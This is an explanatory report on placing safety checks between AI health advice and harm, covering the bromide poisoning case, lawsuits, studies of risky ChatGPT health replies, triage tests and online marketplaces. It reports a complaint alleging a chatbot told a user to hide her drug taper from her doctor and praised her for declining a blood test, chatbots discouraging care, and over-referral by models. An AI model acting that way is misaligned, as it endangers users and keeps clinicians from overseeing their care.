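# Where to place safety checks when people act on AI advice without seeing a professional

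## The routes from AI advice to harm, and where each could be interrupted

A safety check on a health decision is any step at which a person or a piece of software can notice a harmful plan and warn, delay, redirect or stop whoever is about to carry it out. In ordinary medical care, gatekeepers carry out most of these checks. They are professionals, such as prescribers and pharmacists, whose agreement or advice a person normally needs before getting a product or treatment. People can now skip the gatekeeper by asking an AI chatbot what to take, buy or stop taking, and acting on the answer. About a third of US adults use AI for health information or advice, according to a March 2026 poll by the health-policy organisation KFF, cited in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026). Of those who use it for advice, 65% gave quick information as a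 major reason, and 36% said they felt more comfortable looking things up in private.

Checks on harmful advice can sit at four layers: the AI model itself, the retail platform where the person shops, the seller who supplies the goods, and a clinician. The layers a case passes through depend on its route, meaning the sequence of steps from the AI answer to the harm.

### The bromide case

The best-documented example is a poisoning with sodium bromide, a salt once common in sedatives. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who had read about the harms of table salt, which is sodium chloride. He could find literature only on cutting down sodium, so he experimented on himself by cutting out chloride. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of table salt for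 three months. He then came to an emergency department saying that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the hospital put him under an involuntary psychiatric hold. He stayed in hospital for three weeks.

His blood held 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 230 times the upper limit of the normal range (0.9 to 7.3). *Risks to human and animal health from the presence of bromide*, a European Food Safety Authority review, lists infants treated with bromide for seizures who developed skin eruptions or other adverse effects at 890 to 1,230 milligrams per litre.

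Nobody but the man has reported seeing his chat. The doctors could not get the log, and from the dates they could say only that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. They therefore asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with. The reply included bromide and a note that context matters, but it contained no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* later reported that the doctors had asked about chloride in the diet, but the case report does not mention diet in their question. The difference matters because bromide is a reasonable answer to a question about chemistry alone. The news site 404 Media also tried to reproduce the exchange in 2025 and, according to Futurism's *Bro Moment*, readily got bromide as an answer.

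These tests make it likely that the man saw bromide on his screen, but they don't show in what context. He remembered reading that chloride can be swapped with bromide, and Eichenberger and colleagues think the answer probably concerned some other use, such as cleaning. If so, the chemistry was right and the man applied it to his diet himself. A developer could address this by having the model ask what the substitute is for. If the model recommended bromide as food, it made a factual error, which a developer would fix by correcting what the model outputs about bromide.

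Chatbots may no longer make this particular mistake. In *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, Illingworth (2026) gave the man's question to four chatbots in October 2026. None repeated the mistake, though he criticized their answers for what they left out. This was a single informal test, and the question is famous enough that developers have had more than a year to notice it.

### What each layer could have seen

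The model was the only layer that could have detected the man's purpose before he swallowed anything, and its chance of doing so depends on how he worded his question. If he wrote that he wanted to take chloride out of his diet, the chat contained everything a check would need, but if he asked only a bare chemistry question, a follow-up question would have been needed.

The retail platform would have had little way to tell from an order that the buyer planned to consume sodium bromide to avoid chloride. The chemical has lawful uses, and PC Gamer's *A man gave himself an ailment rarely seen* names two that keep it on sale online, as an ingredient in pool cleaner and as a treatment for epilepsy in dogs. The name, address and quantity on an order form would look much the same for any of these purposes. A repeat order might look odd, but pool owners also reorder.

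Much the same is true of the seller, though a seller may at least know what the product does to people. The published accounts report only that the man bought it online, so it is unclear whether he used a marketplace, where an operator and a separate seller could each have checked something, or a seller's own website. They also don't report whether the listing warned against eating the product. Such a warning was about the only check available to a seller who knew nothing about the buyer. The taste would have given little sign of danger. *Bromide of Sodium*, a medical note from 1871, reports that sodium bromide tastes very like common salt and can replace it on bread, butter and eggs.

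No pharmacist was involved at any point on this route, for historical reasons. In the early twentieth century, many nonprescription medicines contained bromide, and doctors thought bromide poisoning (bromism) contributed to up to 8% of psychiatric admissions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) eliminated bromide from these medicines between 1975 and 1989, and cases fell dramatically. But sodium bromide remained on sale as a chemical, outside the shops where staff are trained to ask about it, and Eichenberger and colleagues warn that the internet has made such products easier to get again.

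Clinicians saw the man only once he was ill. He first told them that he took no medicines or supplements, which was true if bromide is counted as salt. The case report suggests that laboratory results led his doctors to bromism. The hospital's chloride test registers bromide as chloride, so it gave a reading of 126 millimoles per litre (normal is 98 to 108) alongside normal sodium, a combination that made little sense. The doctors consulted Poison Control, ruled out aspirin-like drugs and abnormal blood fats as the cause of the false reading, and concluded that bromism was the most likely explanation. The man gave his own account only after he had improved. Packer, a psychiatrist writing in Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025), says instead that the laboratory results did not point to bromism until the exposure came to light. DeVerna and colleagues note that his doctors learned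 about ChatGPT only after days of treatment. This layer ended the poisoning, but three months too late to prevent it.

### What a gatekeeper does

Eichenberger and colleagues presume that a medical professional would have responded to the man's question by asking why he wanted to know, and they think it highly unlikely that an expert would have mentioned sodium bromide at all. They did not test this, and how often professionals do ask would need to be measured. Still, the gatekeeper's check most obviously missing from this case was a question about the man's purpose.

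Gatekeepers also know some of the person's history, or can find it out, which matters because the same product can be far more dangerous to one customer than to another. Packer describes an older diabetic man who drank the stomach remedy Bromo-Seltzer, which then contained bromide, until he was on a hospital ward, hallucinating aliens. His damaged kidneys cleared the bromide slowly. The doctors tried several wrong explanations before Packer noticed the man's belching and asked his wife about it. When she took a blue bottle from her purse, Packer asked how much he used and learned that it was six or seven bottles a day.

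Gatekeepers also control supply. A prescriber can decline to sign and a pharmacist can decline to sell, so their doubts are more than another opinion for the person to weigh.

An ordinary consultation brings all of these checks together. On the bromide route they were split between the model, which could have asked the purpose but had no control over the goods, and the seller, who supplied the goods without knowing the purpose. As far as the published account shows, nobody who knew the man's medical history heard of the plan, and no information passed from one layer to the next. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, answered questions about the case by pointing to its terms, which exclude use for diagnosis or treatment and tell users not to treat the output as a substitute for professional advice. Those terms help only if the user then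 sees a professional, and the case report mentions no such visit before the emergency.

### Five routes

**An unregulated product bought online.** This is the bromide route. It includes supplements, chemicals and anything else not sold as a medicine, and people usually buy these products without talking to anyone.

**A nonprescription medicine bought in a shop or pharmacy.** Packer's Bromo-Seltzer patient followed a similar route before AI advice existed. He took ruinous quantities of a legal remedy, which somebody sold him bottle after bottle. In a pharmacy, a member of staff may stand between the customer and the product, while a supermarket shelf offers only the label. Customers who arrive with a chatbot's detailed plan may differ from Packer's patient, however, because they have less reason to ask the staff anything.

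**A changed dose of a medicine already at home.** In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old woman with epilepsy, sued OpenAI over her death. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) describes the complaint, whose claims no court has yet tested. Wan was taking 400 milligrams a day of lamotrigine, an anti-seizure drug. Before job interviews, she worried that it affected her speech. The complaint says that GPT-4o, the model she was using in ChatGPT, gave her a plan that took the dose to zero over about 25 days from 16 January. She died on or about 12 February, and the medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said she had used an older version that is no longer available.

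No platform or seller could have intervened here, because taking fewer tablets requires no purchase. But the model had plenty of history to draw on, since Wan averaged more than 1,500 messages a week in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026). A check on the length of the taper alone would have passed the 25-day plan, because the FDA's label for the drug calls for a reduction in stages over at least two weeks. Whether someone with epilepsy should stop taking the drug at all is a separate question for their doctor.

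**A request to a prescriber, in person or online.** The person asks for a drug or a change that the AI suggested, and the prescriber has to agree. This check depends on what the prescriber is told. Wan's case involved no such request, but it shows how this can go wrong. She saw a doctor on 29 January, in the middle of the taper. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT had advised her not to disclose the taper, that she declined a blood test which would have measured her lamotrigine level, and that the chatbot praised her for declining. If that is right, the model's failure also kept the doctor from seeing the problem. An online prescriber who works from a form would have even less information.

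**Care delayed or refused.** This route involves no sale or handover of a product. Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that came before a life-threatening pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lungs. OpenAI says the chatbot is not meant to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) reports that in a quarter of 128 high-risk health conversations, the replies validated unhealthy behaviour or encouraged reliance on the model over professional help.

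| Route | Model | Retail platform | Seller | Clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unregulated product bought online | Yes | Yes, on a marketplace | Yes, usually without a conversation | By chance, or after the harm |
| Nonprescription medicine from a shop or pharmacy | Yes | No | Yes, if staff handle the sale | By chance, or after the harm |
| Changed dose of a medicine at home | Yes | No | Not before the next refill | Only if an appointment falls in time |
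| Request to a prescriber | Yes | Only if the service or pharmacy is on one | Yes, when a pharmacy dispenses | Yes |
| Care delayed or refused | Yes | No | No | Only once the person seeks care |

The model is on every route by definition, and on the last route it may be the only layer that comes before the harm. That makes it the obvious place to put a check, but how well a check works there is a separate question.

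### Coverage, detection, uptake and catch rate

To compare layers, we need to know each one's catch rate, which is the share of all harmful cases on a route that the layer stops. The catch rate is coverage multiplied by detection and uptake. Coverage is the share of harmful cases on the route that pass through the layer. Detection is the share of those cases in which the check identifies the problem. Uptake is the share of identified cases in which the person changes course or the seller stops the sale.

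Suppose that 200 people set out to buy a nonprescription medicine that is dangerous for them. Of these, 100 go to a pharmacy where staff handle the sale, and 100 take it off a supermarket shelf, so coverage at the pharmacy counter is 50%. The staff notice the problem in 40 of their 100 customers, so detection is 40%. Of those 40, 30 leave without the medicine, so uptake is 75%. The catch rate is 30 out of 200 people, or 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.75 = 15%.

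A pharmacy could truthfully report that three-quarters of its warnings succeed even though 170 of the 200 people went home with the medicine. Whoever places the checks can also use the breakdown to decide what to spend money on. Training staff can raise detection, but if uptake stayed the same, even perfect detection would bring the catch rate in this example to only 37.5%, because half the customers never come to the counter. In the bromide case, pharmacy coverage was zero, so training wouldn't have helped. At Wan's January appointment, if the complaint is accurate, the clinician was on the route but detection failed.

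A catch rate is meaningful only if it specifies which harm was caught. The emergency department that diagnosed the bromide poisoning stopped further damage but did not prevent the poisoning itself. Figures from a single shop counter are optimistic, because a refused sale counts as a catch even if the customer goes to the next shop. The catch rates of several layers also don't simply add up, since two layers can catch the same case. Finally, a catch rate ignores everyone the check stops for no good reason. A ban on all sales of sodium bromide would have a very high catch rate, but it would also stop people from buying it to treat epileptic dogs.

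Coverage will probably be the hardest part to measure, because it requires counting every harmful case on a route, including those that no layer detected. DeVerna and colleagues point out that harm from a drug can be recorded in an adverse-event report and a clinician's advice is recorded in a chart, but only the user and the company that runs the model can see a conversation with a commercial chatbot. A person who is wrongly reassured by a chatbot may never connect a late diagnosis with the chat. DeVerna and colleagues propose giving people a right of access to their own health conversations, so that patients can show clinicians what the chatbot told them, and reporting harmful exchanges the way doctors report drug side effects.

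## Checking inside the AI model

Every route begins with an AI answer, so checks at this layer could cover every route, but only if all AI models had them. A developer can check conversations on its own products, but some people get health advice from chatbots that others have built or altered. Within one product, the catch rate depends on detection and uptake.

### What a model can do with a risky question

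Suppose somebody asks a chatbot how much ibuprofen to take for a bad back. The developer can train the model to ask about kidney disease and other medicines before answering, to answer with a warning, to suggest a different painkiller, to send the person to a pharmacist or doctor, or to refuse.

Asking is the only one of these responses that gives the model new information. It takes an extra turn, and some users will leave or guess. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave 60 written medical cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Of the 720 replies in ordinary prose, 37% contained at least one direct question. Gemini 3 Flash asked a question in 52% of its replies and Claude Opus in 17%. In 60% of replies, the models gave conditional advice, such as going to the emergency department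 if a blood glucose reading is above a certain level. This saves a turn, but the user has to do the check and may not own a glucose meter. These percentages come from keyword searches, so they are approximate.

A warning is easy for the developer to add and leaves the decision with the user. But if every answer carries one, users will probably learn to skip them all. Suggesting a safer alternative is often more useful, because someone in pain still gets a way to treat it, but the model then has to check the alternative too. For example, paracetamol is usually safer than ibuprofen for someone with kidney disease, but an overdose can destroy the liver.

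A referral hands the case to a gatekeeper, but models can refer people who don't need it. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's health feature on patients who could safely have stayed at home. In 83 of 128 replies, the feature recommended more care than the patient needed, usually a scheduled appointment.

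Refusal keeps the model from contributing to the harm, but it also withholds whatever was useful in the answer. Someone who can see a doctor tomorrow loses a day, while someone with no doctor within reach may get no answer, or get one from a worse source. Only telling that person to see a doctor leaves them in much the same position. A developer could reduce this loss by having the model always include the protective part of an answer, such as which symptoms need urgent hospital care, even when it withholds the rest.

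*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested four filters that run outside the model and found that they stopped some unsafe answers, but blocked unreliably and gave users little safe help instead. OpenAI has worked on the model itself, introducing a training method called safe-completions with GPT-5. It reports that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship in September 2026, is better than its predecessor both at handling unsafe requests safely and at not refusing harmless ones.

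### Risk in real conversations

The best evidence on ordinary use comes from Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*. They paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete chat histories, covering December 2022 to February 2026. Among the 202,590 conversations, they identified 15,555 about health, from 754 of the users.

An AI judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, rated each reply on how likely harm was, how severe it would be and how good the reply's safeguards were. It also gave each reply an overall score from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7. Each conversation took the score of its worst reply, and a score of 3 or below counted as high-risk. The share of health conversations that were high-risk was 20.6% in Nigeria, 21.5% in India, 22.3% in Brazil and 26.3% in Pakistan. Most conversations scored well, with a median of 6, but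 in each country more than half of the users who had asked about health had at least one high-risk conversation.

Questions were most often high-risk when people were closest to acting. Between 40% and 48% of questions about managing a condition were high-risk, as were 33% to 40% of those about symptoms, compared with 8% to 12% of those about general health information.

One of the researchers read 128 of the high-risk conversations to see what had gone wrong. In 61, the advice was wrong or harmful, or lacked a needed warning, and in 56, the model failed to refer the user to a professional or played down the urgency (some conversations had both problems). In 18, the model gave doses of prescription-strength drugs without safeguards, in one case to a pregnant user without suggesting that she consult anyone. In another conversation, it gave a user with severe anaemia advice on diet and exercise.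 Fifty conversations lacked a referral to a professional, while the researcher marked only nine for lacking a safety warning.

For 5,657 of the conversations, from 427 users, the user had revealed something lasting about their health or circumstances in an earlier chat. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had an AI model compile these disclosures into a profile, and the judge rescored the same replies with the profile in view. The high-risk share rose from 29% to 45% overall, and by 13 to 17 percentage points in each country. About a quarter of the conversations first rated low-risk became high-risk.

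Fitness advice changed the most, by 26 to 30 points. A user in India received a plan of heavy compound exercises that scored 6 when the judge knew nothing about the user. The score fell to 1 when the judge knew that the user had earlier mentioned surgery on the small intestine, which made a hernia or internal tearing a serious possibility. In most of the high-risk cases the researchers examined, the relevant fact was already in the user's ChatGPT history. They say the model used this history to personalise its tone and content but not its warnings.

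The size of the rise is less certain than its direction. In the second round, the judge had instructions to look for vulnerabilities, which could lower scores by itself, and could move the overall score by a point for especially vulnerable or well-resourced users. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella partly answer this objection by showing that the three component ratings, which used the same scales both times, also moved towards more risk. But the instruction to look for vulnerabilities could also have affected those ratings. Scoring each reply against some other user's profile would show how much of the rise comes from the instructions alone. The 13 to 17 points also can't be added to the overall rate of one in five, because these conversations were already riskier than average.

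The high-risk share, scored without profiles, rose in every country from ChatGPT's GPT-3.5 version to GPT-5.1. It then fell for GPT-5.2, but that model handled only 30 to 282 conversations per country.

| Share of conversations that were high-risk | GPT-3.5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 10.9% | 28.9% | 13.8% |
| Brazil | 6.2% | 34.6% | 29.7% |
| Nigeria | 4.6% | 30.4% | 10.0% |
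| Pakistan | 22.2% | 37.1% | 23.7% |

This doesn't prove that the models got worse. People may have asked harder questions as they came to trust ChatGPT. The researchers also suggest that newer models may hold longer conversations, which have more chances to fail if each conversation takes the score of its worst reply. But the pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for country and type of question. It also held among the 240 people who had asked both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 about health, whose high-risk share was 19.0% with GPT-5 and 27.8% with GPT-5.1. The data support the researchers' claim, which is only that risk did not decline as OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT.

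All of the study's results depend on an AI judge. One researcher could name a concrete failure in every flagged conversation sampled, but a doctor might not agree that the replies were dangerous, and this check provides little evidence about risky replies that the judge missed. The participants were paid crowdworkers, mostly young and male in India and Pakistan, so the rates don't represent those countries' populations. The data end in February 2026, before OpenAI released the models that people use now.

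No one can calculate a detection rate from "one in five" either, because that would require knowing how many users arrived with a harmful plan and how many of those plans the model caught. The study also doesn't record what users did after reading a reply.

### What people do with the answers

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, observed people using the advice, though in invented cases. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They agreed on the best response to each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to one of three AI models or to a control group, who could use whatever they normally would at home and mostly searched the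 internet.

On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right response in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right response about as often as the people using the models, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

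The transcripts show where the models' knowledge was lost. A relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model, so some of the loss happened before the model gave its answer. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the user gave only part of the relevant information at first, and the user added more symptoms later in only 7 of those. The models were also inconsistent. Two users described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

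The rest of the loss came after the models made their suggestions. They suggested a correct condition in 66% to 73% of cases, but users' final answers included one in at most 34.5%, so about half of the correct suggestions, or more, never reached the user's own list. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were right. Users choosing among them did barely better, with 39% of their final choices correct. In catch-rate terms, the model noticed the problem in perhaps two-thirds of cases, and uptake was about half.

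The participants acted out scenarios, and a person with a real headache might describe it better or take the answer more seriously. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) date from 2024, and current models would very likely do better on their own. People might still do no better with them, because the 2024 models already got most of the answers right on their own. Bean and colleagues also found that scores on medical exam questions hardly predicted how well people did with a model. AI-simulated users got better and less varied results than real people did. A developer that tests only with exam questions or simulated patients could therefore miss these failures.

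Some evidence suggests that newer models are better at asking for what users leave out. For OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians with unlimited time and internet access but no AI wrote replies to health conversations, and other physicians compared these with replies from several models. They judged that GPT-5.5 Instant, the model available to free users, missed warning signs or failed to ask for needed context less often than both the older models and the physicians who wrote replies. This casts some doubt on the presumption by the doctors in the bromide case that a professional would have asked the man why he wanted to know. But the physicians in the study were each writing a single reply, and questions come more naturally in a consultation. OpenAI also ran the comparison on its own models, and it assessed the replies without testing what users did with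 them.

### Emergencies

When the risk is that people delay or refuse care, a model's safety check is mostly to tell them to go to hospital. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, a feature OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 60 short cases and varied each in 16 ways, for example by changing the patient's race or adding a relative who played down the symptoms. The model had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now.

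In 33 of 64 replies about emergencies (52%), the model told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of seeking emergency care. All 64 replies were about either a worsening asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin lets acids build up in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one asthma case, the model identified a blood gas reading as an early warning sign, then discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. It made no such errors in 128 replies about textbook emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions. The model therefore seems to have much more trouble with conditions that are dangerous because they are likely to get worse than with those that already look severe.

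Fraile Navarro and colleagues argue that much of the 52% comes from the test's format. The original prompts forced the model to answer with a letter and forbade it to ask questions. They couldn't access ChatGPT Health in their region, so they tested six general-purpose models on the same 60 base cases, first using the original prompts and then using versions rewritten in a patient's own words. The models answered the rewritten cases in two ways, freely and by choosing a letter. Two AI judges converted the free answers to the four-level scale.

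| Replies that sent the patient to the emergency department, out of 12 | Original prompt, letter answer | Patient's words, free answer | Patient's words, letter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 | 3 or 6, depending on the judge | 12 |
| Asthma, with test results | 12 | 7 or 8, depending on the judge | 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 | 0 | 2 |
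| All four: share rated too low | 17% | 50% | 21% |

Every free answer that counted as too low recommended same-day care. The scale has no level for "today", so the judges put these answers under "within 24 to 48 hours". For ketoacidosis without test results, the typical advice was to check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or couldn't be taken. A physician on the team rated 20 of 23 sampled answers as safe, though the sample was small and not random.

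The retest makes it hard to treat 52% as the rate at which chatbots miss emergencies. It doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because the team did not test it. All six models also rated the symptoms-only asthma case less urgent than its label in most replies, whatever the format. Either the models share a weakness or the original label was too strict, and the team's physician thought the label was open to dispute. Conditional advice is safe if the patient checks their glucose and seeks care when it is high, but Bean and colleagues give little reason to count on that. Fraile Navarro and colleagues themselves call for tests in which the model can ask questions and receive scripted answers.

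The retest also has no bearing on another of Ramaswamy and colleagues' findings, about a ChatGPT banner that offers a crisis line. In 10 of the 14 written cases they tried of people with suicidal thoughts, the banner never appeared. For one patient, it appeared in all 16 versions of the case that gave only symptoms and in none of the 16 that added normal blood results, which have nothing to do with suicide risk. It also appeared more reliably for a patient who had no method in mind than for patients who did. A person who gets no banner can't tell whether the system rated the risk as low or failed to detect it.

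Tests of other models give lower error rates, which vary widely between products. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which covers questions about breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 rated the urgency too low in 4 of its 50 high-risk replies, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 of 50 and Grok 4.1 in 11 of 50. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, the rates were 10% for ChatGPT, 16% for Gemini and 22% for the Chinese chatbot Doubao. ChatGPT, the best of the three, gave a complete crisis response in only 12 of 30 cases. Six models did better on urological cases in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, with 89% accuracy overall, but half of those cases were emergencies, so a program that sent everyone to hospital would have scored 50%.

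A developer could have a model refer cases to a professional when it reports low confidence, but this check would have missed all 23 cases in which chatbots rated an emergency too low in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026). The chatbots had to state how confident they were, and they reported high confidence in 95.6% of ratings, including those 23.

### Dangerous questions and newer models

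In June 2026 Li and colleagues published 1,100 questions that are risky whoever asks them, in ten categories, and counted how often models gave unsafe medical content. The rate was 0.2% for GPT-5.3, 4.1% for GPT-5.5, 7.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 8.7% for Grok-4.3. Most of the categories involve deliberate harm, such as covert poisoning, so the rates are weak evidence of how models answer someone innocently asking what to take. Drug interactions, the category closest to an ordinary question, is also where GPT-5.3, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were most vulnerable. Models may well be readier to explain how two medicines interact because people usually have a good reason to ask. GPT-5 judged the answers, including those from two other OpenAI models, GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5.

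GPT-5.5 also did worse than the older GPT-5.3, another reason not to assume that each release is safer. OpenAI's own scores mostly rise, but the trend depends on the test. Its main public test, HealthBench, has 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians wrote the marking criteria, according to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026). The scores below run from 0 to 100 and are adjusted for length, since longer answers tend to collect more points.

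OpenAI (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 58.3 on HealthBench, up from 57.0 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models score 95.5 on HealthBench Consensus, which uses only criteria that physicians agreed on. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gives 95.2 for the older GPT-5.1 Instant and 94.7 for GPT-5.5 Instant, so the Consensus score has hardly changed over several releases. OpenAI believes its best models are approaching the limit of what HealthBench can measure. If so, the points they still miss may reflect disagreements about marking, but they could also include the same dangerous mistakes each time, and readers can't distinguish these possibilities from the total score.

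OpenAI now recommends HealthBench Professional for tracking progress. Astra scores 64.7 on it and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 60.5. Newer models don't always score higher. Vellum, an AI software company, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 60.9 and the later Fable 5.1 at 56.6. But according to *InclusionMed* (2026), the benchmark's 525 cases are questions from clinicians, so it doesn't test whether a model notices that a member of the public is about to do something dangerous. PatientSafetyBench, which has 466 short questions written from the patient's side, comes closer to testing this, although each question is a single message.

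The model a person gets can also depend on whether they pay. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.5 Instant scored 38.4 in May, while the full GPT-5.5 scored 51.8 in figures OpenAI released later. Yet OpenAI wrote in June that GPT-5.5 Instant now performed about as well as its best models across a group of health evaluations that includes this one. An update between May and June might explain the discrepancy, or the other tests in the group might. Anyone relying on such a claim should ask for the score of the exact version that free users get. In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that the share of health replies with a possible factual error fell by 71% in two months, but without the starting rate, a reader can't tell how common these errors still are.

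### Conversations and facts the check can't reach

OpenAI lets outside developers publish customised versions of ChatGPT in an online store, with their own names, instructions and tools. In January 2026 Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (2026), in *Do No Harm?*, found 6,233 medical versions and tested 1,500 of them. Between 25% and 30% of those tested scored below the researchers' threshold for factual accuracy. Of the 1,000 most used, 54% appeared to break OpenAI's usage policies, compared with 34% of the 250 least used, based on an automated reading of their descriptions and settings.

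These figures are rough. The accuracy test gave each chatbot an exam-style clinical question and repeated it five times, and a statistical clustering of the scores set the line between compliant and non-compliant. Most of the chatbots also matter little for coverage, because 86% had fewer than 100 conversations. Only 15 had more than 100,000 each, and a store operator with limited staff could review those by hand. User ratings wouldn't help the operator choose, since 91% of the chatbots had none. Among the 1,000 most used, neither reviews nor the number of conversations had any real relationship with accuracy.

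Other models run outside the original developer's control. A chatbot's protection comes partly from how the developer trained the model and partly from the software around it, such as ChatGPT's crisis banner. A company that builds its own service on a downloadable model gets only the training, and further training can undo that. Meta's small Llama 3.1 model gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of Li and colleagues' questions. UltraMedical, a version that other developers had trained further on medical material, did so for 61.2%. Further medical training doesn't always have this effect, since another medical version of the same model stayed at 4.8%. But a buyer can't assume a product is safe because its name includes the word "medical", and should ask for test results on the altered model.

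Everyday questions can also lead to less serious problems. *A cross-sectional evaluation of Large Language Model answers to dental questions* tested models directly, without added safeguards. The potential for harm was highest for questions about home remedies for toothache or whitening, and some replies suggested substances that could damage teeth.

Even a model with good safeguards can't use a fact it doesn't have, such as a diagnosis the user never mentions. To try to fill this gap, OpenAI lets US adults link their medical records and Apple Health data to ChatGPT (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). In an earlier trial, the health feature had its own space within ChatGPT, but people with access had over 70% of their health conversations outside it. OpenAI has since made the linked information available in any conversation, with the user's permission. If someone with kidney disease asks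 about ibuprofen without mentioning their condition, the model could then see the diagnosis in their records and warn them.

It is unclear whether it will, because ChatGPT often had the relevant history in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's conversations and still gave unsafe advice. Records can also be out of date or incomplete. OpenAI notes that a medicine may stay on the list after a patient has stopped taking it. A hospital also has no reason to list a chemical that somebody bought online. The patient may not be the account holder, either. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, 11% of women's health conversations in Nigeria and 9% in Pakistan were about a dependent, such as a child. A model that checked a child's dose against the mother's records could wrongly approve it, so it would first have to establish who will take the medicine.

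The model also has little information about what happens after the conversation. Unless the chatbot is also a shopping assistant, the model gets no information about whether the person bought anything, which brand or strength arrived, or how long they have been taking it. ChatGPT had no way to detect that the man in the bromide case had started using his salt substitute unless he went back and mentioned it.

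## Checking on online marketplaces and in online pharmacies

A check made when someone places an order can draw on different information from a check made in the chat. The operator of a marketplace, a website where many independent sellers offer goods under the operator's rules, knows what the person bought, how much, what else they have ordered and where the parcel is going. It doesn't know why they want the product, what illnesses they have or what a chatbot told them. An online pharmacy can ask buyers about their health, but it often can't verify their answers.

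### What a marketplace operator can do

The simplest measure is to ban the listing, which requires no information about buyers. A ban that worked would stop every order for the product on that marketplace, including harmless ones. Audits suggest that banned products still get listed. For *In plain sight*, the UK consumer organisation Which? searched marketplaces for products matching 702 official safety alerts from the year to August 2025. It found nearly 800 that were identical or highly similar, all available for immediate purchase.

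Which? shared its listings with the marketplaces in October 2025. When it checked again, Alibaba, Shein, Temu and The Range had removed all of them, and Amazon had removed 85%. On eBay, 93% were gone, though some of these listings had ended on their own, and 58% of the Etsy listings were still live. These figures overstate how well the platforms find such listings themselves, because Which? had already done the searching. Products can also stay on sale after a regulator names them. *An Observational Study of Regulatory Violations Related to Online Tobacco Product Marketing*, which covers 47 online retailers, found that 57 (35%) of the 165 products the FDA had named as unlawfully marketed were still on sale.

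Removal totals don't show how many unsafe or banned products remain on sale. Germany's five largest shopping platforms removed nearly 70 million items in November 2025, about 30 million of them unsafe or banned, according to a consumer association's analysis in osna.fm's *Online Danger*. Test purchases aren't representative, because inspectors target products more likely to have problems. French inspectors anonymously bought more than 600 products from seven foreign marketplaces in 2025, concentrating on riskier categories such as toys and electrical goods, and Retail Insight Network reports that 46% were both non-compliant and dangerous. The UK's product safety office (OPSS) likewise favoured cheap, little-known goods, including some with poor reviews, in its *OMP product testing programme* (2023).

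Most of these audits looked for goods that are dangerous in normal use, such as a badly wired lamp. The sodium bromide in the bromide case was a legitimate product that one man used as food. A marketplace operator could probably find sodium bromide more easily than badly wired lamps, by searching for the chemical name, but would then have to decide whether to stop pool owners from buying it too. The operator may also have little reason to look. CHOICE's *Delivering Danger* (2026), a formal complaint by an Australian consumer body, argues that marketplaces escape responsibility for unsafe goods by acting as intermediaries.

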